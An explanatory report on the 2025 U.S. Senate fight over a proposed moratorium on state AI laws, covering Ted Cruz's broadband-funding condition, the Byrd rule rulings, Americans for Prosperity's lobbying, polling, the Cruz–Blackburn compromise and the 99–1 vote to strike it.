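# Americans for Prosperity and the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the AI moratorium

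## The proposed ban on state AI laws and Cruz's broadband condition

In the summer of 2025, the United States Senate considered a large budget bill that included a federal moratorium on state and local laws regulating artificial intelligence. Senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, and President Trump signed the bill without it on July 4, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

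Americans for Prosperity (AFP) was one of the free-market groups that endorsed the moratorium. Charles and David Koch, brothers who ran a refinery, pipeline and petrochemical business, founded it as a political advocacy organization. David has since died, and Charles still backs the group. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, a critical account from a climate news site, put AFP's spending on the 2024 elections at more than $157 million. AFP also has activists who lobby legislators and contact voters. For the 2025 budget bill, it ran a $20 million campaign and, by its own count, held more than 1,500 meetings with lawmakers, knocked on nearly 500,000 doors and made over 475,000 phone calls. That campaign covered a tax and spending bill of more than 1,000 pages, so the figures indicate the group's reach but are weak evidence of its effort on AI.

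### Reconciliation, the Byrd rule and BEAD

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. Budget reconciliation limits debate, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Republicans used it for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed the Senate 51–50 with the vice president breaking the tie. As part of that bill, the AI moratorium could have passed without the Democratic votes that a standalone bill would have needed.

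The obstacle is the Byrd rule, which bars provisions without a real budgetary effect from a reconciliation bill. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) identified two of the rule's six tests as threats to the moratorium. A provision fails if it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian's advice on these questions is not binding, but keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes, and a party with that many votes doesn't need reconciliation.

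The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program became part of the dispute because every state wants a share of its $42.45 billion in federal money. Congress created the program in late 2021 to extend internet service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025), it makes grants to 56 states and territories through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department.

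Much of the later dispute depended on the budget term "obligate." To obligate money is to commit it legally to a recipient, and to "deobligate" it is to take the commitment back. By June 2025 NTIA had obligated the whole $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had spent only a little of it, on things like administration and workforce training. They still needed federal approval of their final plans before anyone could start laying cable.

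### The House version

The moratorium started in the House. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The ban also covered AI systems and "automated decision systems". This last category was the broadest, covering any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, that produces a score, classification or recommendation meant to influence or replace a human decision.

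The ban would have let states keep laws whose main purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. States could also have kept enforcing generally applicable laws, which apply whether or not AI is involved, as long as those laws treated AI the same way as other technology doing a comparable job. Under these exceptions, a state could have enforced a fraud statute but probably not a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) notes that by the time the House passed the bill on May 22, the text also exempted provisions that carry criminal liability.

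The moratorium was a plain case of preemption, federal law overriding state law, which made it vulnerable in the Senate. Supporters argued that it belonged in a budget measure because the same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its own computer systems. They also argued that a uniform national market would grow faster and yield more tax. Neither argument does much to satisfy the Byrd rule. The ban would have worked the same way without the $500 million, and extra tax from a faster-growing AI industry is clearly an incidental budgetary effect. When reporters asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune, whether the provision would stand up, he answered "we'll see".

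### Cruz's text of June 5

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to make the moratorium a budget matter by writing it into the law that governs BEAD. His committee released a draft on June 5, and reporters gave conflicting accounts of it. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) includes the full text.

The draft added $500 million to BEAD and allowed states to spend program money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. The added money was there from the start of the Senate's work, though some later accounts date it to the end of June. The House had also included $500 million, but for a different purpose.

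The condition was in subsection (p), which barred NTIA from obligating any "amounts made available to carry out this section" to a state that was not complying with the moratorium. "This section" meant the whole BEAD statute, so the bar applied to every future BEAD commitment, whichever appropriation the money came from. A separate clause let NTIA deobligate grants it had already awarded to noncompliant states, so those states could also lose money from the original $42.45 billion.

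Subsection (q) contained the moratorium, which would have applied even to a state that turned down all the broadband money. It provided that "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" its AI laws for ten years, and "eligible entity" is BEAD's term for a state or territory. A week later, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, made the same point in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, and the subsection's wording supports it.

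Cruz had kept the House's flat ban and added a financial penalty, but little of this came through in the first reports. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* reported that the ban was gone and that only the $500 million carried a condition. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) got closer, reporting that the Commerce Department could claw back existing grants.

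### The parliamentarian's rulings and the rewrites

On Saturday, June 21, Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian's first ruling had favored Cruz, finding the provision compatible with the Byrd rule. The version she approved had by then been changed to a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025), and Cruz published it on June 25.

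Besides the new label, the ban in subsection (q) now bound only states that received BEAD money after the bill became law, which turned a flat prohibition into a condition on a grant. Cruz also set aside $25 million of the $500 million for NTIA to negotiate bulk purchasing deals with suppliers of AI infrastructure. But both subsections kept the phrase "this section", according to the quotations in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), a later article from the Center for American Progress. Subsection (p) also expanded slightly to cover money obligated for the spending of "any other subgrantee", meaning the internet companies that states pay to build networks.

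That evening the parliamentarian met Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat. On Thursday Cantwell told reporters that Cruz had to rewrite the provision. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) cited a source who said the rewrite was needed because it was unclear whether the condition applied to $500 million or to $42 billion. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican opponent of the moratorium, called the second review "unusual but wonderful". Cruz's spokesperson would not discuss private consultations and advised Democrats not to "wishcast in public".

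On Friday, June 27, Senate Democrats announced the parliamentarian's ruling that the provision could stay in the bill as long as its conditions "only apply to the new $500 million", according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Senate Republicans released another text the same day. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the measure, conceded that the new text addressed nearly every problem the think tank had raised about the older broadband money.

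The U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* is the text of the five-year compromise that Cruz reached on June 29 with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. In this text, both the funding bar and the pause refer specifically to the new $500 million. The phrase "this section" no longer appears in the two places where it caused the problem. Arnold and Bullock (2025) listed what was new in the compromise that night in *The AI Moratorium*, but their list did not include the money clauses.

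### Was it $500 million or $42 billion?

Cruz's account hardly changed all month. His committee said in a June 25 statement that a state had to pause its AI rules "if-and only if" it chose to take a share of the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). His office added that all the older BEAD funds were already obligated, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the provision applied only to the unobligated $500 million. By this reasoning, a condition on future commitments cannot affect commitments already made.

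In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell described two ways the AI condition could still reach money that NTIA had already committed to the states. The states had not yet committed that money to internet providers, and the new language about subgrantees might apply when they did. NTIA could also deobligate a state's grant and obligate it again with the AI condition attached. The first route depends on a generous reading of "obligated", while the second follows directly from the June 25 text.

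Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, agreed with Cruz in *The AI Moratorium* that subsection (p) covered only new money, but found that the clawback clause "clearly and unambiguously" reached all $42.45 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, had also weakened Cruz's case by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which an optional program that some states might decline could hardly do. Cantwell therefore had the stronger argument about the June 25 text, and the parliamentarian's order for a rewrite supports that conclusion.

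The final wording is harder to judge. Cantwell's office used the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a 2024 law, SB 149, that requires businesses in some circumstances to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. If NTIA had divided the new money, minus the $25 million set-aside, in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received roughly $3.5 million.

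Cruz is right about what happens if Utah turns down the $3.5 million. The pause does not bind the state, so it can keep enforcing SB 149. The new clawback clause does not apply either, because it covers only states that have been given some of the new money.

If Utah accepts the new money, it must certify that it is complying with the pause. Haykel, who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the moratorium, rated SB 149 as likely to be voided under the earlier drafts. The later exceptions seem unlikely to save it, because they protect generally applicable laws and SB 149's disclosure duty applies only to generative AI. If Utah then penalizes a company for failing to disclose its chatbot, the state is out of compliance, and NTIA "may" deobligate "grant funds awarded to" it. The clause does not limit those funds to the new $3.5 million, so the $317 million,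 about ninety times as much, is also at risk.

So Cruz's $500 million figure correctly identified which states had to comply, but it was misleading about how much a state that accepted the condition could lose. His office largely accepted this, telling reporters that states could have BEAD funding rescinded only if they took the extra money, which did not mean the older money was safe. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a newly signed AI law in Texas, Cruz's own state, would probably put the state's share of the money at risk.

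Utah might also have faced lawsuits. Bullock and Arnold thought that private parties could probably enforce the pause, since courts had allowed such suits under a similarly worded airline law. A company accused of breaking SB 149 could then have raised the pause as a defense, whatever NTIA did about the grant. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that private enforcement was itself a Byrd rule defect, because a right given to outsiders is not a "necessary term or condition" of a grant. As far as they could tell, the parliamentarian had not ruled on it.

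Cantwell's last objection was that states might not be free to refuse the $500 million. Her office argued on June 30 that Lutnick could distribute it under BEAD's existing formula and refuse to approve any state's broadband plan that left it out. The text appropriates the sum "to carry out the Program", without ordering states to accept it or setting up a separate application for those who want it. States still needed federal approval for their final plans, due on September 4, and the Commerce Department had already revoked its approval of three. Her concern was therefore reasonable, though no clause in the bill required officials to use their leverage that way. Cruz's office replied that Cantwell's office was "still wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). By then, senators had begun voting on amendments.

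## Why Americans for Prosperity and its allies backed the pause, and how they lobbied

AFP asked for a moratorium about two months before the House voted for one. On March 14, 2025, AFP energy policy fellow Faith Burns and senior technology analyst James Czerniawski responded to a federal request for ideas on President Trump's planned AI Action Plan. Their response, *AI Action Plan* (2025), counted more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI since January, or about 11 a day. They argued that because AI products cross state lines by design, separate rules in every state would create "a massive compliance cost regime" that stifles competition.

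Burns and Czerniawski proposed "a moratorium to establish a learning period on AI for Congress and federal regulators". The phrase doesn't specify whose rules would stop, but their precedent makes clear that they meant state and local ones. They cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited state and local taxes on the internet. Congress passed it as a temporary measure and made it permanent in 2016, which they praised. That history could reasonably add to concerns that a ten-year AI pause might never end.

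The idea of a learning period came from a 2024 post by Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. AFP's comments follow that post closely, citing the same 1990s precedent and quoting the same lines from Colorado's governor about the burden of state AI laws. Thierer's proposal would have limited new federal AI mandates as well as state laws, and he expected to leave states some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. But the House version restrained only state and local governments and had no exemption for education or insurance.

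Much of AFP's comments was unrelated to state AI laws. Burns and Czerniawski asked for faster permits for energy projects and suggested leasing federal land for data centers. DeSmog connects these requests to Charles Koch's company, which sells oil and gas, uses AI across its operations and has begun building data centers through its real estate arm. That commercial interest could well explain the energy proposals, but it explains AFP's support for the moratorium less well, because a state rule on chatbots hardly affects gas sales.

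### The case against a patchwork of state laws

Supporters of the pause called the growing set of differing state AI laws a "patchwork". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made their case in a June 9 letter to Senate leaders, arguing that the patchwork's costs would fall hardest on small businesses. By then, state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

Supporters of the pause reasoned that much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A ten-person startup has to work out what a Colorado statute requires just as Google does, but it has far less revenue to pay the lawyers. If dozens of states pass their own laws, the rules end up favoring the large companies that many legislators want to restrain. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2025) told the Senate majority leader that contradictory state laws posed "existential risks" to early-stage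 companies. The Chamber also cited its own finding that 25% of small business owners weren't using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns, although those concerns could just as easily be about privacy or copyright as about state AI laws.

The Chamber also argued that one state's AI law can affect people in states that have passed none. A developer that wants to sell one product nationwide has good reason to build it to satisfy the strictest large state, so a California statute can determine what Texans, who have no vote in California, can buy. The usual states' rights objection to preemption then becomes an argument for it, because without preemption one legislature can override the choices of all the others. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called the moratorium the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax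 Bill to Override State Laws*. Americans for Tax Reform made a constitutional argument, that AI is "plainly interstate commerce" and therefore Congress's to regulate.

Supporters tied these arguments to competition with China. Doug Kelly, who runs the tech-aligned American Edge Project, told The Texas Tribune that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Legal uncertainty may well slow investment, but neither the Chamber nor the NVCA estimated by how much.

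The pause's most credible supporter was Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado. He had signed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 while warning that it could deter competition. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), he supported suspending state AI laws for several years so that Congress could write "a true 50-state solution". Polis had dealt with the problem as a governor and had no product to sell, so his support is better evidence for the pause than a trade group's.

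Supporters also denied that a pause would leave people unprotected. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer told House members that civil rights law, product recalls, lawsuits over defective products and bans on deceptive practices already covered AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who advised in 2024 that existing state laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

The figure of 1,000 bills was the weakest part of the case for the pause, because it counts bills introduced, and most never become law. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* reported that more than 20 states had passed AI legislation. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejected the claim that the state measures formed a burdensome patchwork, calling them "reasonable, targeted, easily administrable rules".

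Differing state rules are also normal in American business. Insurers answer to a separate regulator in each state, and every state has its own law on when a company must tell customers about a data breach. AFP argued that AI is different because it doesn't stop at a state line. That argument is convincing for laws about how companies build models, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. One example is SB 1047, the California bill on the most advanced models, which AFP attacked in March, the year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

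Many state AI laws instead govern how AI is used, and companies can comply with those one state at a time. A business can tell customers in Utah that they are talking to a chatbot and change nothing elsewhere. The House version blocked both kinds of law, although the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, claimed in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* that the pause restricted only laws on the "architecture, design, or training" of models. The patchwork argument would support a pause that narrow, but not one that also covered laws on use.

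Supporters never had a good answer to the objection that nothing would replace the state laws. *A Dangerous Plan to Win the AI Race Is Circulating*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, conceded that companies find uniform laws easier to follow but objected that Congress was undercutting the states "without offering federal legislation in its place". The Chamber wrote that the pause would give Congress time to adopt rules "as necessary", and the NVCA wanted federal standards alongside it. The bill contained no such standards and set no deadline for writing them. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a poor guide because banning a tax requires no replacement policy, whereas banning state safety rules leaves the safety question open.

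Some people accepted the patchwork argument but wanted a smaller measure. *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (Fung, 2025), written for the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, proposed a three-year pause that Congress would pass as an ordinary bill.

### What AFP did in June

In its two-sentence public statement on the moratorium, AFP wrote that a "patchwork of state AI laws would strangle innovation & crush startups" and that the moratorium "hits pause on that chaos". Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee reprinted the statement in an undated press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The committee issued the release on the day of the parliamentarian's second ruling, so it dates from about June 27.

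The release linked to the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, also undated and probably from the same week. Its 41 entries include AFP and its sister group, the LIBRE Initiative. A listing is evidence that a group gave its endorsement, but not that it lobbied. The committee also defined support loosely. In the release, the Information Technology Industry Council praised the $500 million for AI infrastructure, but the passage the committee quoted didn't mention a pause on state laws.

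AFP's own accounts of its work that month are about taxes. It called its campaign for the budget bill "Protect Prosperity". The group held 135 meetings on Capitol Hill in June "to support pro-growth tax reform", according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Issues Key Vote Alert, Urges House to Quickly Concur with Senate* (2025). Advocacy groups use key vote alerts to tell lawmakers which votes the groups will hold them to. AFP issued this one on July 1, the day the Senate removed the moratorium, and urged the House to accept the Senate's bill as it stood. The alert doesn't mention AI. Asking the House to restore the moratorium would have delayed the tax cuts, and AFP evidently wasn't willing to risk that.

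The same priorities appear in what AFP published after the bill became law. *Tell Congress*, its petition against members who had opposed the bill, criticized them on taxes, the border, energy and spending. Emily Seidel, AFP's chief executive, reviewed the year's victories in *Built to deliver* without mentioning the AI fight. She quoted Senator Mike Crapo, who called AFP "the biggest ally we had" in getting the bill passed. AFP had influence with Republican senators that summer, but there is little sign that it used much of it on AI.

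Its lobbying disclosures are weaker evidence of the same thing. In the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), which AFP filed on October 20, the group listed its work on the budget bill as preventing a tax increase and protecting the standard deduction and small business tax credits, with no mention of AI. But the filing covers only July through September, so AFP's lobbyists may still have raised the moratorium with senators in June.

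On this evidence, AFP supported the moratorium but was not one of its main organizers. It took a leading role only later, when it "spearheaded" a coalition letter on preemption, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*.

### What the allies did

The business groups did more visible lobbying. Five other national associations and nearly 200 state and local chambers signed the Chamber's June 9 letter. Some of the more unexpected names on the committee's list, such as the Meat Institute, are there because they signed it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 91 people lobbying on AI for the Chamber in 2025, more than for any other organization. That count covers the whole year and every AI issue, so some of them may not have worked on the moratorium.

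Americans for Tax Reform, another free-market group, was more active in public than AFP. Its president, Grover Norquist, urged senators in a post on X to support the moratorium, and the group explained why Cruz's broadband condition had a better chance under the Byrd rule than the House version. Club for Growth, which backs conservative candidates, said in a statement that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death". NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, wrote to the Senate that a pause would spare startups from navigating 50 different regulatory frameworks.

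R Street mainly supplied expertise. Thierer testified to a House subcommittee in favor of a moratorium and co-wrote one of the early legal guides to the proposal. The committee's list omits both R Street and the NVCA, which sent its letter on June 26.

The American Innovators Network ran the closest thing to a conventional pressure campaign. A spokesperson told the Tribune that the group was contacting Senate offices and using targeted emails, calls and texts. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One, a political reform group that opposed the moratorium. That total covers every issue they lobbied on, and only two of the eight, Meta and Google (whose parent company is Alphabet), are on the committee's list, which also includes the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst.

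Alliance for the Future (2025), a group that favors AI development, understated the measure's scope when it told Senate leaders on May 28 that the House language "temporarily prevents new AI-specific state laws from taking effect". The measure would also have stopped states from enforcing the AI laws they already had. The National Retail Federation read the text correctly and supported a moratorium on "both future and existing" laws.

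Some of the moratorium's supporters also underestimated the opposition to it. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the tech-backed Abundance Institute, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted it was even among the ten most controversial provisions in the bill.

### What voters wanted

Both sides used polls. TechNet, a network of technology executives that supported the moratorium, commissioned one from Morning Consult in early June and published the questions in its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that led a coalition against the moratorium, hired Echelon Insights and published the results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group, published a third poll, conducted with YouGov, in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by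 a 3-to-1 Margin*.

| Sponsor | Voters | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | 2,065 | Do you prefer one national AI development policy, or 50 states with their own? | 71% national, 29% states; 76% to 24% when asked again at the end |
| Common Sense Media | 1,022 | Should the budget bill stop states from regulating AI for ten years? | 59% opposed |
| Institute for Family Studies | 763 | Do you support the AI moratorium? | 55% opposed, 18% in favor, 27% unsure |

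TechNet did not ask voters about a pause. It asked them to choose between one national policy and 50 state ones "even if neither is exactly right", with no option for wanting both or being unsure. It then asked a series of questions that repeatedly mentioned the 1,000 state bills and competition with China, and only one of those questions gave an argument for state action. After that, TechNet repeated the original question and used the higher result in the headline of its press release, *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025). Support for a national policy rose by only five points between the two answers, so the preference looks real.

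Common Sense Media also asked a loaded question. It found that 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", wording few people would dispute. Its 59% figure is more useful because it concerns the provision itself, and a different pollster got a similar number for the Institute for Family Studies.

These results are compatible. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In TechNet's, 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Voters seem to have wanted a federal AI law that left the states some room to regulate, and the moratorium provided neither the law nor the room. Republican voters opposed the ten-year ban by 50% to 31% in the Common Sense Media poll. That result probably mattered most to Cruz, because it meant Republican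 senators had little to fear from their own voters if they voted against the ban.

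## The opponents' case, the five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

Opponents of the moratorium argued that it would remove existing protections without replacing them. By June 2025 states had passed laws on AI-generated sexual images, cloned voices and undisclosed chatbots. Andrews noted in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Congress had done little beyond regulating sexually explicit deepfakes.

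Seventeen Republican governors (2025) made this case to congressional leaders on June 27. They cited Arkansas, which had set copyright guidelines for generative AI, protected residents from having their likeness used without consent, and banned the creation of sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children. They wrote that the moratorium would suspend such laws for ten years while states waited for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". They also objected to settling the question in a budget bill without a proper public debate.

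The governors exaggerated when they wrote that the provision would stop states from regulating AI "in any way". It had always exempted generally applicable laws, and since June 25 it had covered only states that took new broadband money. But it did threaten many of the laws the governors wanted to protect, because those were written specifically for AI.

Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She warned that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The moratorium's supporters could answer that Garcia was able to sue without any new AI law, much as Thierer had told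 the House. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and many states wanted rules that applied beforehand.

In May, 40 state attorneys general called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms", StateScoop reported. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against the House version. They included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. State officials rarely like losing power to Washington, so their opposition isn't surprising. The Republican signatures are better evidence of how unpopular the measure was, because those legislators were criticizing part of their own president's main bill.

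A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), led by groups including Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to the Senate on June 30. The signers ranged from the NAACP and Greenpeace USA to anti-trafficking groups and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

### Why conservatives split

AFP and its free-market allies saw state AI laws as government getting in the way of business, but other conservatives worried more about the companies themselves. The Associated Press traced their distrust to the COVID-19 pandemic and recent elections, when they believed social media companies had stifled speech. To them, a pause on state laws looked like a favor to those companies.

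Mike Davis, a conservative activist, made that argument on the show of Steve Bannon, the right-wing podcaster. He called the moratorium "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and urged viewers to call their senators. He said he also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, also opposed the measure. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage said everyone in the movement wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". Thierer thought hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor".

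The fight also put AFP and its allies in an awkward position on states' rights. Whatever the merits of their interstate commerce argument, they were asking Congress to overrule Republican governors. Those governors had praised the bill's tax cuts in the same letter that opposed the moratorium, so a Republican senator could side with them on AI and still vote for the tax bill that AFP wanted most.

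### The Cruz–Blackburn version

Blackburn had planned to offer an amendment striking the moratorium. She dropped the plan on Sunday, June 29, after Cruz agreed to shorten the pause from ten years to five and to exempt the kinds of state law she cared about most. These included Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from having their voices copied without consent. Axios reported that Blackburn was "pleased" with the changes, and Engadget's *Moratorium on state AI laws set to pass, with some exemptions* treated the matter as nearly settled.

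The text of the compromise, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), gave examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But it protected those laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, to "reasonably effectuate" those laws' broader purposes. It did not define "undue" or "disproportionate".

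Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of children shows how the test might have worked. Suppose Arkansas had accepted some of the new money and then acted against a company whose app made such images. The company would have argued that the ban regulates an AI system, which it clearly does. Arkansas would have needed an exemption, and its best hope would have been the list's mention of child sexual abuse material.

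The burden test would have come next. The company could have argued that a ban on AI images is disproportionate, however good the reason for it, because it falls entirely on AI. The word "or" in the test would have helped the company, because a burden can be fully justified and still fall mostly on one technology. Arkansas could have replied that it was only applying to AI a rule that already covers photographs, so the burden on AI was not disproportionate.

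Arkansas could also have argued that the burden test didn't apply to its law. The burden phrase comes at the end of a long list, right after "a body of common law" (rules that judges develop case by case, such as those on negligence), so it might qualify only that last item. Bullock and Arnold considered this reading unlikely because the comma before the phrase suggests that it applies to the whole list. They thought the text would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

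That conclusion seems stronger for the ELVIS Act than for the Arkansas ban. Few judges would want to rule for the maker of such an app, and the comparison with photographs is sound. But Arkansas would still have had to fight the case, and a law aimed specifically at AI would have been harder to defend than an older statute covering sexual images of children however they were made. The House version had avoided some of this trouble by exempting provisions with criminal penalties, but the Cruz–Blackburn version had no such exemption.

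R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal. It argued that the new examples only spelled out what was already true of generally applicable laws. The more likely danger, it argued, was that the exemption would be too loose to restrain the states, which would "find creative ways to contort" it and regulate AI under another name. It also argued that a longer and more precise list would only have encouraged every interest group to ask for its own exemption. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, Neil Chilson also thought the wider exemption made Blackburn's preferred laws safer.

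R Street's prediction is plausible for future laws, since legislators could have written them with the test in mind. It is less reassuring about existing laws, because the Arkansas legislature couldn't have known that naming AI in a statute might make it unenforceable.

Some critics said the compromise was worse than the ten-year version. Calemine (2025), writing to senators for the AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation, called it "dangerously worse" because the burden test applied to common law. Someone harmed by a carelessly designed AI product can sue for negligence, and the earlier exemption for generally applicable laws would probably have protected that suit. Under the compromise, the company could have argued that the claim placed an undue burden on its AI.

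Calemine was right about the wording, since the test covers common law however the comma is read. The practical danger was probably smaller than the letter suggested. Bullock and Arnold thought common law was so general that it was unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, though a company could still have called the burden "undue". They were more worried about state laws on facial recognition and data protection, which might have lost an exemption they previously had. The compromise could have blocked more laws than the original while it was in force, though it would have ended sooner.

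The coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that, with only $500 million to divide, states that had AI laws and healthy budgets would probably refuse the money and keep enforcing those laws. This should have bothered supporters too, because the patchwork would have survived in the states that had done most to create it.

### The last day

On Monday, June 30, the Senate began its vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes that precedes passage of a reconciliation bill. Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, included the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO alongside Bannon and Davis, who complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Axios noted that the amendment would need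 only four Republicans if every Democrat supported it.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise that evening, less than 24 hours after agreeing to it, saying its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Her spokesperson told Axios that she now supported removing the whole provision. She and Cantwell then introduced an amendment that read "Strike section 40012." Susan Collins of Maine joined them as a sponsor, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, another Republican, also signed on.

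The Senate reached the moratorium after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1. Thune had arranged for Cruz to bring up the compromise first. Cruz did, telling senators that it had been "set to pass" a few hours earlier and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. He blamed its collapse on "outside interests", naming Communist China, Governor Newsom of California and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, among others. Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium.

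"In this body, your word is your currency," Cruz said, in an obvious rebuke to Blackburn. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

Blackburn thanked Cruz for trying to find a solution but said there had been "problems with the language". She argued that Congress had shown it could not legislate on emerging technology. It had failed to pass an online privacy law or the NO FAKES Act, a bill on AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, while the states were already protecting children and entertainers. She then asked for a recorded vote.

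The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Cruz and Thune both voting for removal. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had announced that weekend that he wouldn't run again, cast the only vote against removing it. Tillis opposed the budget bill's Medicaid cuts and said that retiring gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. That remark doesn't explain his vote to keep the moratorium. Party loyalty is an unlikely reason, since he voted against the bill itself a few hours later.

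The Senate passed the bill around midday on Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote. Tillis, Collins and Rand Paul of Kentucky were the only Republicans to vote against it. The House could have restored the moratorium, but the Senate would then have had to vote again. Some members, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, were also threatening to oppose a final bill that contained it. The House accepted the Senate's text on July 3 by 218 votes to 214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Trump signed the bill the next day.

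### What the tally measures

Cantwell said the Senate had come together to defend "good state consumer protection laws". Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, likewise presented the vote as bipartisan agreement on the dangers of a moratorium. Both had won an important victory, but the 99 votes overstate the opposition to the moratorium.

After Cruz withdrew the compromise, senators could only remove the ten-year moratorium or keep it, so those who preferred a five-year pause could no longer vote for one. Supporters of the ten-year version could see that its author had given up on it and that their opponents almost certainly had the votes to remove it. Voting against removal would have associated them with an unpopular moratorium without saving it.

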